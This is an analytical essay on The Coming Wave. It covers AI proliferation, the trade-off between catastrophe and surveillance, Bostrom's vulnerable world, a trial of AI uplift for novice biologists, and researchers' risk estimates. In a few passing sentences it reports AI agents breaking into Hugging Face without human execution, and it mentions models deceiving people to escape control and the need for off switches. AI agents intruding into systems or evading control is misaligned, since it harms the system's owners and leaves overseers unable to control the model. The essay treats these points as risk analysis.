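Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct later. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which is a reason for caution even when nobody can yet say what the harm would be.

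### Why AI and synthetic biology might spread faster

Suleyman and Bhaskar identify four features of the new technologies that make them harder to contain.

The first, asymmetry, means that a small group can do damage out of proportion to its size. Their example, according to SuperSummary, is a band of Ukrainian soldiers, engineers and drone hobbyists who attacked Russian vehicles and a supply base in 2022 with cheap drones carrying small explosives. Hyper-evolution is very fast improvement, in which developers test and revise designs in software before making anything physical. In 2020, for instance, an AI system screened 100 million molecules and found a new antibiotic, halicin. Omni-use means that one technology serves a huge range of purposes, military as well as civilian. Autonomy is the ability to act without constant human supervision. They consider it the feature with the least precedent,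 since every technology has some degree of omni-use and asymmetry.

Only some of these features support the fourth premise. Omni-use increases demand and hyper-evolution lowers costs, so both should make a technology spread. Asymmetry mainly makes the spread more dangerous. Autonomy may attract buyers who want to save on labour, but it matters for containment mainly because the system may do things nobody intended. A technology could have all four features and still stay with a few organisations if it were expensive enough.

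The book also lists five incentives that keep development going:

- **Competition between states.** China's research spending rose from 12 per cent of America's to 90 per cent by 2020, and each country fears that the other will gain a decisive lead.
- **The culture of research.** Scientists gain status by publishing. DeepMind learned early on that leading researchers chose employers partly by whether they could publish there.
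- **Profit.** When the railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830, its promoters expected 250 passengers a day and had 1,200 within a month, and investors poured money into railways.
- **Global problems.** Societies need new technology to feed people and to replace fossil fuels.
- **Ego.** Scientists and founders want to make history and to beat their rivals.

Together these explain why, if one company stops work on a technology, another will probably continue. Suleyman and Bhaskar think a determined government could in theory suppress most of them at home but could not get rid of a foreign rival. That makes competition between states the hardest to remove.

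The other incentives are less fixed than the chapter title, "Unstoppable Incentives", implies. Research culture has already changed. Leading AI companies used to publish their methods in detail, but several now keep most of the important ones secret because openness conflicts with the profit motive. This secrecy slows the spread of AI, even though nobody intends it as containment.

The largest fall in price is in synthetic biology. Suleyman and Bhaskar report that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022. That is at least a millionfold drop, or roughly a halving every year. But sequencing only reads DNA. To make a dangerous virus, someone would have to synthesize the DNA, turn it into a living organism and keep the organism stable, and not all of these steps have become a million times easier.

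### Open models, prices and training costs

Three trends show how fast AI capabilities spread. The first is the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (Cottier, You and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open models had trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months on its own capabilities index. The gap changes with every major release, and such tests may overstate the abilities of open models if their developers trained them with those tests in mind. Still, a lag of a few months to two years is far shorter than the delays in the historical cases.

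Prices have also fallen very quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the cost of using a model that scores as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad multiple-choice exam. In November 2022, processing a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models work with, cost $20. By October 2024 it cost 7 cents, a 286-fold fall in 23 months, or about nineteenfold a year. Few technologies in the book became cheaper nearly as fast. The rate depends heavily on the task, and some of the fall may reflect companies accepting lower profits to win customers.

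The cost of training the most advanced models, by contrast, has risen. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that it had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Very few organisations can pay that, so frontier AI is becoming more exclusive.

These trends are compatible, because the frontier becomes more expensive while any fixed level of capability becomes cheaper. For containment, what matters is how long it takes before a dangerous capability comes within reach of people who would misuse it. If a capability first costs C dollars to train, a group can spend B dollars, and the cost falls by a factor of k each year, the wait in years is

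T = ln(C / B) / ln(k).

Suppose that C is $1 billion, B is $1 million and the training cost falls threefold a year. Then T is ln(1,000) / ln(3), or about 6.3 years. A government that knew this would have time to prepare if it did not delay.

But the group does not have to train a model if someone else publishes the weights. It then needs only enough computing power to run the model, and the wait shrinks from six years to however long open developers take to catch up. The group could also skip training if it got weights stolen from a closed laboratory. Publication and theft both depend much more on human choices than the falling cost of computation does. Some companies publish their weights for business reasons or on principle and could stop, and laboratories can spend more on security.

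The conclusion that AI will spread by default is therefore right about AI in general and about any particular level of capability, given enough time. It is much less certain for the newest and most powerful models, whose spread in the first few years depends largely on what a small number of companies and governments decide.

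## The dilemma between open spread and surveillance

If AI and synthetic biology spread by default, some people who obtain them will want to do enormous harm. A government can leave the technologies open and accept that risk, or try to stop those people before they act. Since nobody knows in advance who they are, stopping all of them seems to require watching everyone. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect openness to end in catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, and prevention to end in a surveillance state that sacrifices freedom and progress to eliminate risk. They consider both outcomes intolerable and call this the dilemma.

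Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that giving up the technologies would not escape the dilemma. The glossary of *The Coming Wave* defines the dilemma as the growing likelihood that new technologies "and even their absence" will lead to catastrophe or dystopia. They expect the world's population to start shrinking this century and resources to come under strain, and they think that just standing still would probably require global productivity to double or triple. They grant that some people might call stagnation a third pole, making the dilemma a trilemma. This is an argument against giving up new technology in general, but a society that abandoned only gain-of-function research, in which scientists deliberately make pathogens more lethal or infectious, would not stagnate.

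The dilemma depends on three claims: that small groups are gaining the ability to cause mass harm, that preventing that harm requires surveillance of nearly everyone, and that no other response would be good enough.

### Why the nation-state is at risk from both sides

Suleyman and Bhaskar start from what they call the grand bargain. Citizens let the state monopolise force and in return expect it to keep order, provide public services, and use new technology while limiting the damage it does.

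New technology can break the bargain by making the state too weak to keep its side. Suleyman and Bhaskar list several "fragility amplifiers", including cheap autonomous weapons, fake video and audio, mass unemployment from automation, and accidents. In 2007, for example, a leaking pipe at Britain's Pirbright Institute, a high-security laboratory, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that cost £147 million. Each failure gives people more reason to doubt that the state can protect them. At the extreme, Suleyman and Bhaskar imagine small groups that run their own schools, hospitals and defence, as Hezbollah does in parts of Lebanon.

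The same technology can make the state too strong. About half of the world's billion surveillance cameras are in China, according to Suleyman and Bhaskar, and countries such as Ecuador and Ethiopia have bought Chinese surveillance technology. They expect a catastrophe to make this much worse, because frightened people would demand more control. New powers would weaken the checks on government, which would make the next expansion of state power easier.

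The two outcomes are not strictly alternatives. A catastrophe could bring on the dystopia, or a country could suffer both at once. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely, but in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Suleyman and Bhaskar themselves say that neither failing states nor authoritarian ones can contain the technology.

They nevertheless rely on the state to contain AI. NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the American military's National Defense University, identifies strengthening the nation-state as Suleyman's main hope. This is awkward for the argument, because a state strong enough to contain AI would have many of the powers that the book warns about. It would differ from the dystopia only if courts, voters and legislatures could still restrain it.

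### The narrow path

Suleyman and Bhaskar call the course between the two outcomes the narrow path, and define it as a balance between openness and closure. In passages quoted in Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI*, they write that humanity must walk this path "forever", that a single misstep is enough to fall off, and that too much control is as dangerous as complete openness.

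If this is literally true, humanity will almost certainly make a fatal misstep eventually unless the yearly risk keeps shrinking. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, for example, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero after that. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect the risk to grow as the technology becomes cheaper and more powerful. Any lasting solution therefore has to make missteps less likely over time, or less deadly.

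The idea of a balance also gives little guidance about particular policies. A supporter and an opponent of compulsory licences for AI developers could both claim to be on the narrow path.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

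Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Sooner or later, someone would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen. He thinks it was luck that real nuclear bombs turned out to be much harder to make.

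His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

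- states cannot reliably detect and stop every individual or small group that plans something almost everyone condemns;
- the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake;
- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" thought experiment removes the first feature. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If the activity looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station checks the video and can send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output.

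Some simple arithmetic shows why he considers anything so extreme. Let N be the number of people who have the means to cause a catastrophe, p the share of them who would try, d the chance that the police stop an attacker in time, and s the chance that an attack which goes ahead becomes a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then

N × p × (1 − d) × s.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Suppose the share is one in a million, ten million people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and every attack succeeds unless the police stop it. There would then be ten attackers. To keep the expected number of catastrophes to 0.01, the police would have to stop 99.9 per cent of them, and ordinary policing stops a far smaller share.

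But the formula has other terms. A government would get the same result, with no extra policing, by limiting the means to ten thousand people instead of ten million. Defences that stopped 999 out of 1,000 attacks from becoming catastrophes would work equally well.

### Where Bostrom and the book part ways

Bostrom agrees with Suleyman and Bhaskar that nobody can uninvent a technology and that giving up technology altogether would itself be a disaster. All three fear small groups with great destructive power. Bostrom's hypothesis is broader because it also covers dangers from states with an incentive to strike first, and from millions of ordinary people who each do a little damage, as with global warming. Surveillance of citizens does little to stop a state from attacking, so Bostrom thinks the world would also need effective global governance.

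The main disagreement is about surveillance. The book treats a high-tech panopticon as one of the two outcomes to avoid, while Bostrom treats it as a possible remedy and thinks that, together with global governance, it would protect against most of the vulnerabilities he describes. He argues that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent occasional region-wide destruction. Because an attack might come with only hours or days of warning, he also considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused. Under his hypothesis, it would even be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose safety on everyone else.

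Bostrom doesn't recommend any of these measures outright. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might never allow reform, and he doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh the risks overall. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Suleyman and Bhaskar are much surer that the danger is coming, but they are far less willing to accept the measures he describes for the sake of safety.

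### Whether AI helps novices make a virus

In the book, Suleyman recalls a seminar at which a speaker said that DNA synthesizers cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a garage bench. The speaker concluded that one person probably already "has the capacity to kill a billion people". If so, N in the formula would already be large, and AI might increase it by giving expert advice to anyone who asked.

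The best direct test of this is a randomised controlled trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked their access to AI tools.

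The participants had to complete five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a type of virus not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and those judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so, so AI made no detectable difference. It may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7 per cent with AI and 62.5 per cent without, a statistically significant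 difference.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI also tended to get further before they failed. However, the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

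These results count against the claim that AI had already enabled ordinary people to make viruses by 2025. Even with two months, a working laboratory and simplified tasks, more than nine in ten participants failed, with or without AI. Real attackers would also have to obtain the materials and set up the laboratory, steps the trial left out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 killed nobody.

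The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gives no help. Its designers had expected completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were beginners with four hours of training in using AI, so the results can't show how much AI helps a graduate biologist, who is better able to spot a wrong answer. The models are also now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Microsoft helped to found. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but, according to the paper, no authority over the design.

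Biology may also be a poor guide to other kinds of harm. Much laboratory skill is manual and hard to convey in a text conversation. Attacking computers requires no manual skill, and an AI agent can carry out the steps itself. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without a person carrying out the steps, although a leading AI laboratory was running them, rather than a small group of criminals.

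### Control without watching everyone

The book's argument about surveillance is largely a prediction about politics. Frightened governments may well choose mass surveillance after a disaster, but that doesn't make it the only way to prevent one. Suleyman and Bhaskar favour narrower measures. Suleyman thinks screening all DNA synthesis would greatly reduce biological risk without unduly restricting civil liberties. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesizer. He also suggests that some laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff.

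For AI, the equivalent is a choke point, a stage of the supply chain that very few firms control. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Suleyman and Bhaskar count six companies that dominate industrial-scale cloud computing. A government could require such firms to identify their customers and report very large training runs. This would be intrusive for perhaps a few dozen businesses, but it would leave everyone else's private life alone. (It might also entrench the largest developers, which is a separate objection.)

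Choke points work only while the dangerous activity needs something scarce. Training a frontier model takes many scarce chips, but running a finished one takes far fewer. If an ordinary laptop could one day run a model that guides people through making a pandemic virus, chip makers could no longer stop it. Controls on DNA synthesis would fail in the same way if the machines became common in private garages. Bostrom says of his imaginary bomb that restricting access to the ingredients is useless once they are everywhere.

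International enforcement is another weakness. In Issues in Science and Technology, Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that any nation or international body could detect and prevent every dangerous AI project. Because the chip industry is concentrated, a handful of governments could do much of the enforcement, but they would have to keep cooperating while competing with one another.

Controlling frontier AI and most DNA synthesis today doesn't require watching the whole population. The dilemma becomes much harder to escape if cheap, ordinary equipment gains dangerous capabilities. A government that controls the choke points can use the time before that happens to prepare.

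### Defence instead of control

One way to prepare is to make attacks less damaging, which lowers s in the formula. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for this in *My techno-optimism* (2023) under the name "defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that protect without giving more power to a central authority. Examples include air filters that remove viruses, early detection of outbreaks, and software that is much harder to hack. An air filter removes a virus no matter who released it, so it protects people without spying on them.

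In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also prefer resilience to restricting access, but they are less alarmed about AI itself. They expect it to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the recipient's email system is a better place to stop fraud. They also argue that restricting access makes society brittle. If safety depends on restricting a few models, a single leak can defeat the policy, and nobody will have built other defences.

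This last argument is persuasive even to someone who favours containment. If choke points only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, people will need defences when the delay ends. The prediction of slow change is less reassuring. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI system because it has to test the system, train staff and satisfy regulators, but a criminal can skip those steps.

Bostrom partly accepts the case for defence. He has long argued for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. But he doesn't think this is enough where attack has a lasting advantage over defence, as may be true of nuclear weapons.

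Whether biology is like that remains uncertain. In 2020 it took about eleven months to get from the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence to the first authorisation of a thoroughly tested vaccine in a Western country. A faster and deadlier virus could have killed hundreds of millions of people in that time. Good masks and clean indoor air would work from the first day against almost any airborne disease, but only if people had stockpiled the masks and installed air filters beforehand. In computing, defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, but the owners of millions of machines then have to install the fixes.

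Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he considered building controls into industrial AI hardware so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. That is a choke point, although he would use it to buy time for defence and would exempt personal computers. Defence also needs substantial government involvement, since few private buyers will pay to protect strangers from a pandemic that may never come.

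## Pessimism aversion among technologists

Safeguards against a catastrophe have to be ready before it happens, but Suleyman and Bhaskar think the people best placed to prepare them mostly avoid thinking about the danger. They call this pessimism aversion, which the book's glossary defines as a tendency, especially among elites, to "ignore, downplay, or reject narratives they see as overly negative". In the first chapter, Suleyman describes it as a gut reaction in which people frightened by a dark possibility analyse it badly and then turn their attention to something else. He thinks nearly everyone does this to some degree, but that it is most common among people in secure and powerful positions.

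### Two meetings

Suleyman's evidence is mostly personal. He ended his presentation to technology leaders with a still from *The Simpsons* in which the townspeople advance with clubs and torches. He told the audience that "the pitchforks are coming" for them. They stared at him blankly, then objected. They asked why economic statistics showed no sign of the job losses he predicted, and said AI would create new demand and therefore new jobs. They conceded that there might be some risks, but said people had always found solutions.

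The second meeting was the university seminar, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, at which a professor warned about home-made pathogens. The audience squirmed, then objected that such diseases were surely difficult to create and that someone could surely lock down the databases or secure the equipment. Suleyman was shaken but said nothing. That evening he joined everyone for dinner and chatted as normal. He writes that he was stuck in this state of mind "for too long".

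The dinner is better evidence of aversion than either discussion, because Suleyman believed the warning and carried on as if he hadn't heard it. In the discussions, people gave reasons, some of them good. The trial by Hong and colleagues later gave some support to the doubt about how easily an amateur could make a virus. It doesn't refute the professor, who had in mind people with graduate training or determined self-taught amateurs, but it was reasonable to doubt him. Suleyman infers fear from how the listeners behaved, but people who weren't afraid could have raised the same objections.

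### Regulation as an evasion

Pessimism aversion could explain why well-informed people are not acting on the danger, even if it is as serious as Suleyman and Bhaskar claim. Without such an explanation, the inaction would look like evidence that the danger is exaggerated. The term also covers people who agree with the criticisms of technology but, in Suleyman's words, "nod along without actually taking any action".

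He sees the same aversion in many supporters of regulation. In a passage quoted by Business Monthly, he calls regulation "the classic pessimism-averse answer" and a simple way to "shrug off the problem". He argues that laws take years to pass while the technology changes every week, that governments are short of skilled staff and busy with other crises, and that regulators prepare only for what they can anticipate. He is just as hard on the industry's critics. In a passage quoted by Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), he says they put too much faith in "writing theoretical oversight frameworks or op-eds calling for regulation".

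These are good reasons to doubt that regulation will be enough, but they don't show that its supporters are avoiding the subject. An official who spends three years drafting a law on engineered viruses has thought about the problem. The charge fits only people who call for regulation without asking which rules would work or who would enforce them. Suleyman himself called for licences for powerful AI systems when the book came out. A review in the magazine of Raspberry Pi, the computer maker, argues that by the final chapter he uses "containment" to mean something close to regulation, and that regulation has often succeeded, as with cars and chemical weapons. If that is right, his own plan includes regulation, the answer he calls an evasion.

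### Other explanations for inaction

The glossary calls pessimism aversion a variant of optimism bias, the tendency to expect things to turn out better than they do. But an optimist can listen to a warning calmly and sincerely think it unlikely, whereas a pessimism-averse person finds it hard to listen to. The review in Issues in Science and Technology describes Suleyman's idea as motivated reasoning, or reaching the conclusion one wants to reach. People can want a conclusion because the alternative frightens them or would cost them money, and Suleyman's account is about fear. Some people have also examined the containment argument and rejected one of its premises.

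The book's chapter on incentives suggests another possibility. A chief executive may fully accept the danger and still see no point in stopping alone, because a competitor would carry on.

| Explanation | What the person thinks | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism aversion | Avoids the question, or believes the warning and puts it out of mind | Avoids information about the risk; becomes more worried when made to work through it |
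| Optimism bias | Sincerely expects a good outcome | Forecasts prove too hopeful on many subjects, including ones that are not frightening |
| Financial interest | Whatever suits the business | Opinions follow the money and shift when the person changes jobs |
| Reasoned disagreement | Rejects a particular premise | Can name the premise and changes position when the evidence on it changes |
| Competition | May accept the risk in full | Would stop if rivals stopped too, and supports rules that bind everyone |

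Researchers can observe avoidance directly. Economists have found, for instance, that investors check their portfolios less often when markets fall. Suleyman cites no comparable evidence for AI. Surveys of what experts believe are a weaker test of avoidance, but they can show whether experts refuse to consider the worst outcomes.

### What AI researchers say when asked

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, which has questioned AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of the 2,778 participants answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean answer was 16.2 per cent.

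AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The median estimate had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three pooled wordings of the question, answered by 1,489 people, 51 per cent put the risk at 10 per cent or more and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more.

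Most of these researchers were willing to consider the worst case. In 2023, 68 per cent thought that machines able to outperform people at every task were more likely to turn out well than badly, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. In the latest survey, 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety. They disagreed about what pace of development would make them most hopeful about the next five years, with 34 per cent choosing a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one.

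Nine out of ten people whom AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and those who did may differ from the rest. A reader who commented on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers with little concern about AI had been less likely to open the 2023 survey, which had a 15 per cent response rate. Pessimism aversion would also keep people away, though for the opposite reason. The 51 per cent who answered at least 10 per cent in the latest survey are about 760 people, or 3.8 per cent of the addresses. The survey therefore shows that hundreds of published researchers take the risk seriously, but the views of most of the others remain unknown. Self-selection can have a very large effect. Before a public event at Harvard about the existential risk from AI, the audience's mean answer to nearly the same question was 50.5 per cent.

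Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to AI Impacts' survey in 2023 after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective, and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens it. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it assigned three versions of the question at random and that each produced a median of 5 or 10 per cent. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one choice of words, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's complaint, since all three versions mention extinction. His refusal is a good example of reasoned disagreement, because he read the questions and said what he thought was wrong with them.

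Responses to an open question are very different. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, claims that the least worried people have not engaged with the issue. Suleyman's theory would predict that, but people also spend little time on ideas they find implausible.

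The two results are compatible, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about a more immediate risk. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of respondents thought that false information spread with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and about 70 per cent thought the same of dangerous groups gaining tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46 per cent were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. People with a general aversion to bad news would presumably avoid the first two subjects as well. If researchers are avoiding any subject, it is loss of control in particular, and they may just think it less likely.

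Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer, much smaller poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Of these, 63.7 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

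None of these surveys covers the people in Suleyman's boardroom. The latest AI Impacts survey includes almost no founders or chief executives. AI Impacts thinks that even ordinary researchers at the frontier companies are under-represented in it, because those companies now publish less in the venues it sampled.

### Loud warnings in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of racing to build systems they could not fully control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

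Others soon gave similar or higher estimates. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly estimated 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

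A general aversion to pessimism among technologists should have made public warnings about AI rare, but well-known figures had already disagreed openly about how large the risk was. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from under 0.01 per cent (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

Suleyman could answer that these warnings came mostly from researchers, while he was criticizing the powerful. Some evidence supports this. In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected statements by technology executives for The Obsolete Newsletter and found that, among the heads of the largest technology companies, only Elon Musk had said explicitly that AI could cause human extinction. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving.

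But Lovely's evidence often points to financial interest more than fear. He recounts that in 2014 Mark Zuckerberg asked Musk to tone down his warnings so that lawmakers would not think companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Sam Altman was not too frightened to think about extinction in 2015, when he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He then co-founded OpenAI, and in November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. Lovely attributes such changes mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and possible regulation, though he allows that people may have changed their minds.

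Some critics suspect that the warnings are advertising, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Lovely replies that if this worked, far more executives would do it. This is a good argument against an industry-wide plot, but it doesn't rule out opportunism by a few. One of his readers pointed out that Altman's record also fits someone who used fear to win support for OpenAI and stopped once safety became expensive. Advertising probably doesn't explain Coxon's warnings, since he attacked his employer as he left.

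The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, yet all three companies continue to build it. Competition explains this better than pessimism aversion does. A vivid book might persuade leaders who are avoiding the subject to face the danger, but leaders who already see it and don't trust their rivals to stop need an enforceable agreement.

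The public may fit Suleyman's picture more closely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful. Yet an ordinary person who gave up chatbots would hardly change the risk, so continuing to use them isn't proof of denial.

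### A label that can dismiss anyone

The main objection to the idea of pessimism aversion is that people can use it to discredit a critic without making an argument. The term applies equally to people who reject the risk, raise practical doubts, agree but do nothing, or propose regulation. Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false, and Suleyman's opponents could just as easily say that he enjoys predicting disaster. He first has to establish that the danger is real, and once he has, the psychology adds little to his case.

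Suleyman's own record shows how easily someone can be accused of pessimism aversion. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described himself as the "weirdo in the corner" who raises the alarm, and said he was neither an optimist nor a pessimist. But he also called the focus on superintelligence a distraction, and rejected the idea that a model might deceive people and get "out of the box" just because developers had given it certain capabilities. The Hugging Face break-in came three years later. The simplest explanation is that Suleyman honestly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, but he did not consider that explanation for the founders who doubted his forecast about jobs.

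Shapiro finds a similar blind spot on climate change. He calls Suleyman "strikingly and conveniently optimistic" for expecting AI to solve it, and asks why AI could not then solve the containment problem as well.

In an interview with Herrera (2026, *Microsoft AI chief*) on 14 September 2026, Suleyman dismissed Hubinger's estimate as "not really a helpful frame". There is a reasonable case for this, since nobody can calculate the chance of an event that has never happened, and AI Impacts itself warns that expert estimates of this kind may be inaccurate. Suleyman also did more than acknowledge that people were "genuinely concerned". He said in the interview that nobody should create something they can't control and called on companies to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties. Microsoft published its draft code the same day.

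But he dismissed the number without saying what was wrong with it. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which bears directly on whether a company should train such a system at all. His own book says that "even a slim chance" of such outcomes requires urgent attention. Fear could explain the remark, but so could financial interest, given his position at Microsoft.

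In the same interview he listed obstacles to Amodei's plan to let independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Someone would have to find a neutral third party, define what the evaluators would do, set a date and settle the details with regulators. These are sensible concerns, as were some of those the founders raised with him in the boardroom, but a hostile listener could call them the same hedging he heard at the seminar.

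## The ten-step agenda for containment

Suleyman and Bhaskar close *The Coming Wave* with ten steps that they think could make containment possible. They arrange the steps in concentric circles, with safety engineers in the middle, then companies and governments, and the general public at the edge. As a practical test, Suleyman suggested in his January 2024 essay that a society that has contained AI must be "capable, at the limit, of saying no". By December 2026 nearly every step had some counterpart in practice, but few of these counterparts gave anyone the power to say no.

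### Safety research

The first step is a safety research effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. Suleyman and Bhaskar count three or four hundred AI safety researchers at the top laboratories in 2022, against thirty to forty thousand AI researchers overall. They suggest a law requiring frontier companies to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety, perhaps a fifth. They also want a reliable off switch for any system that could run out of control. The later steps depend on the tests and safeguards this research produces, though the research doesn't slow AI by itself.

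The nearest counterparts are public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and the safety teams inside AI companies. The European Union's AI Act specifies what companies must test and report but not how much they must spend on safety.

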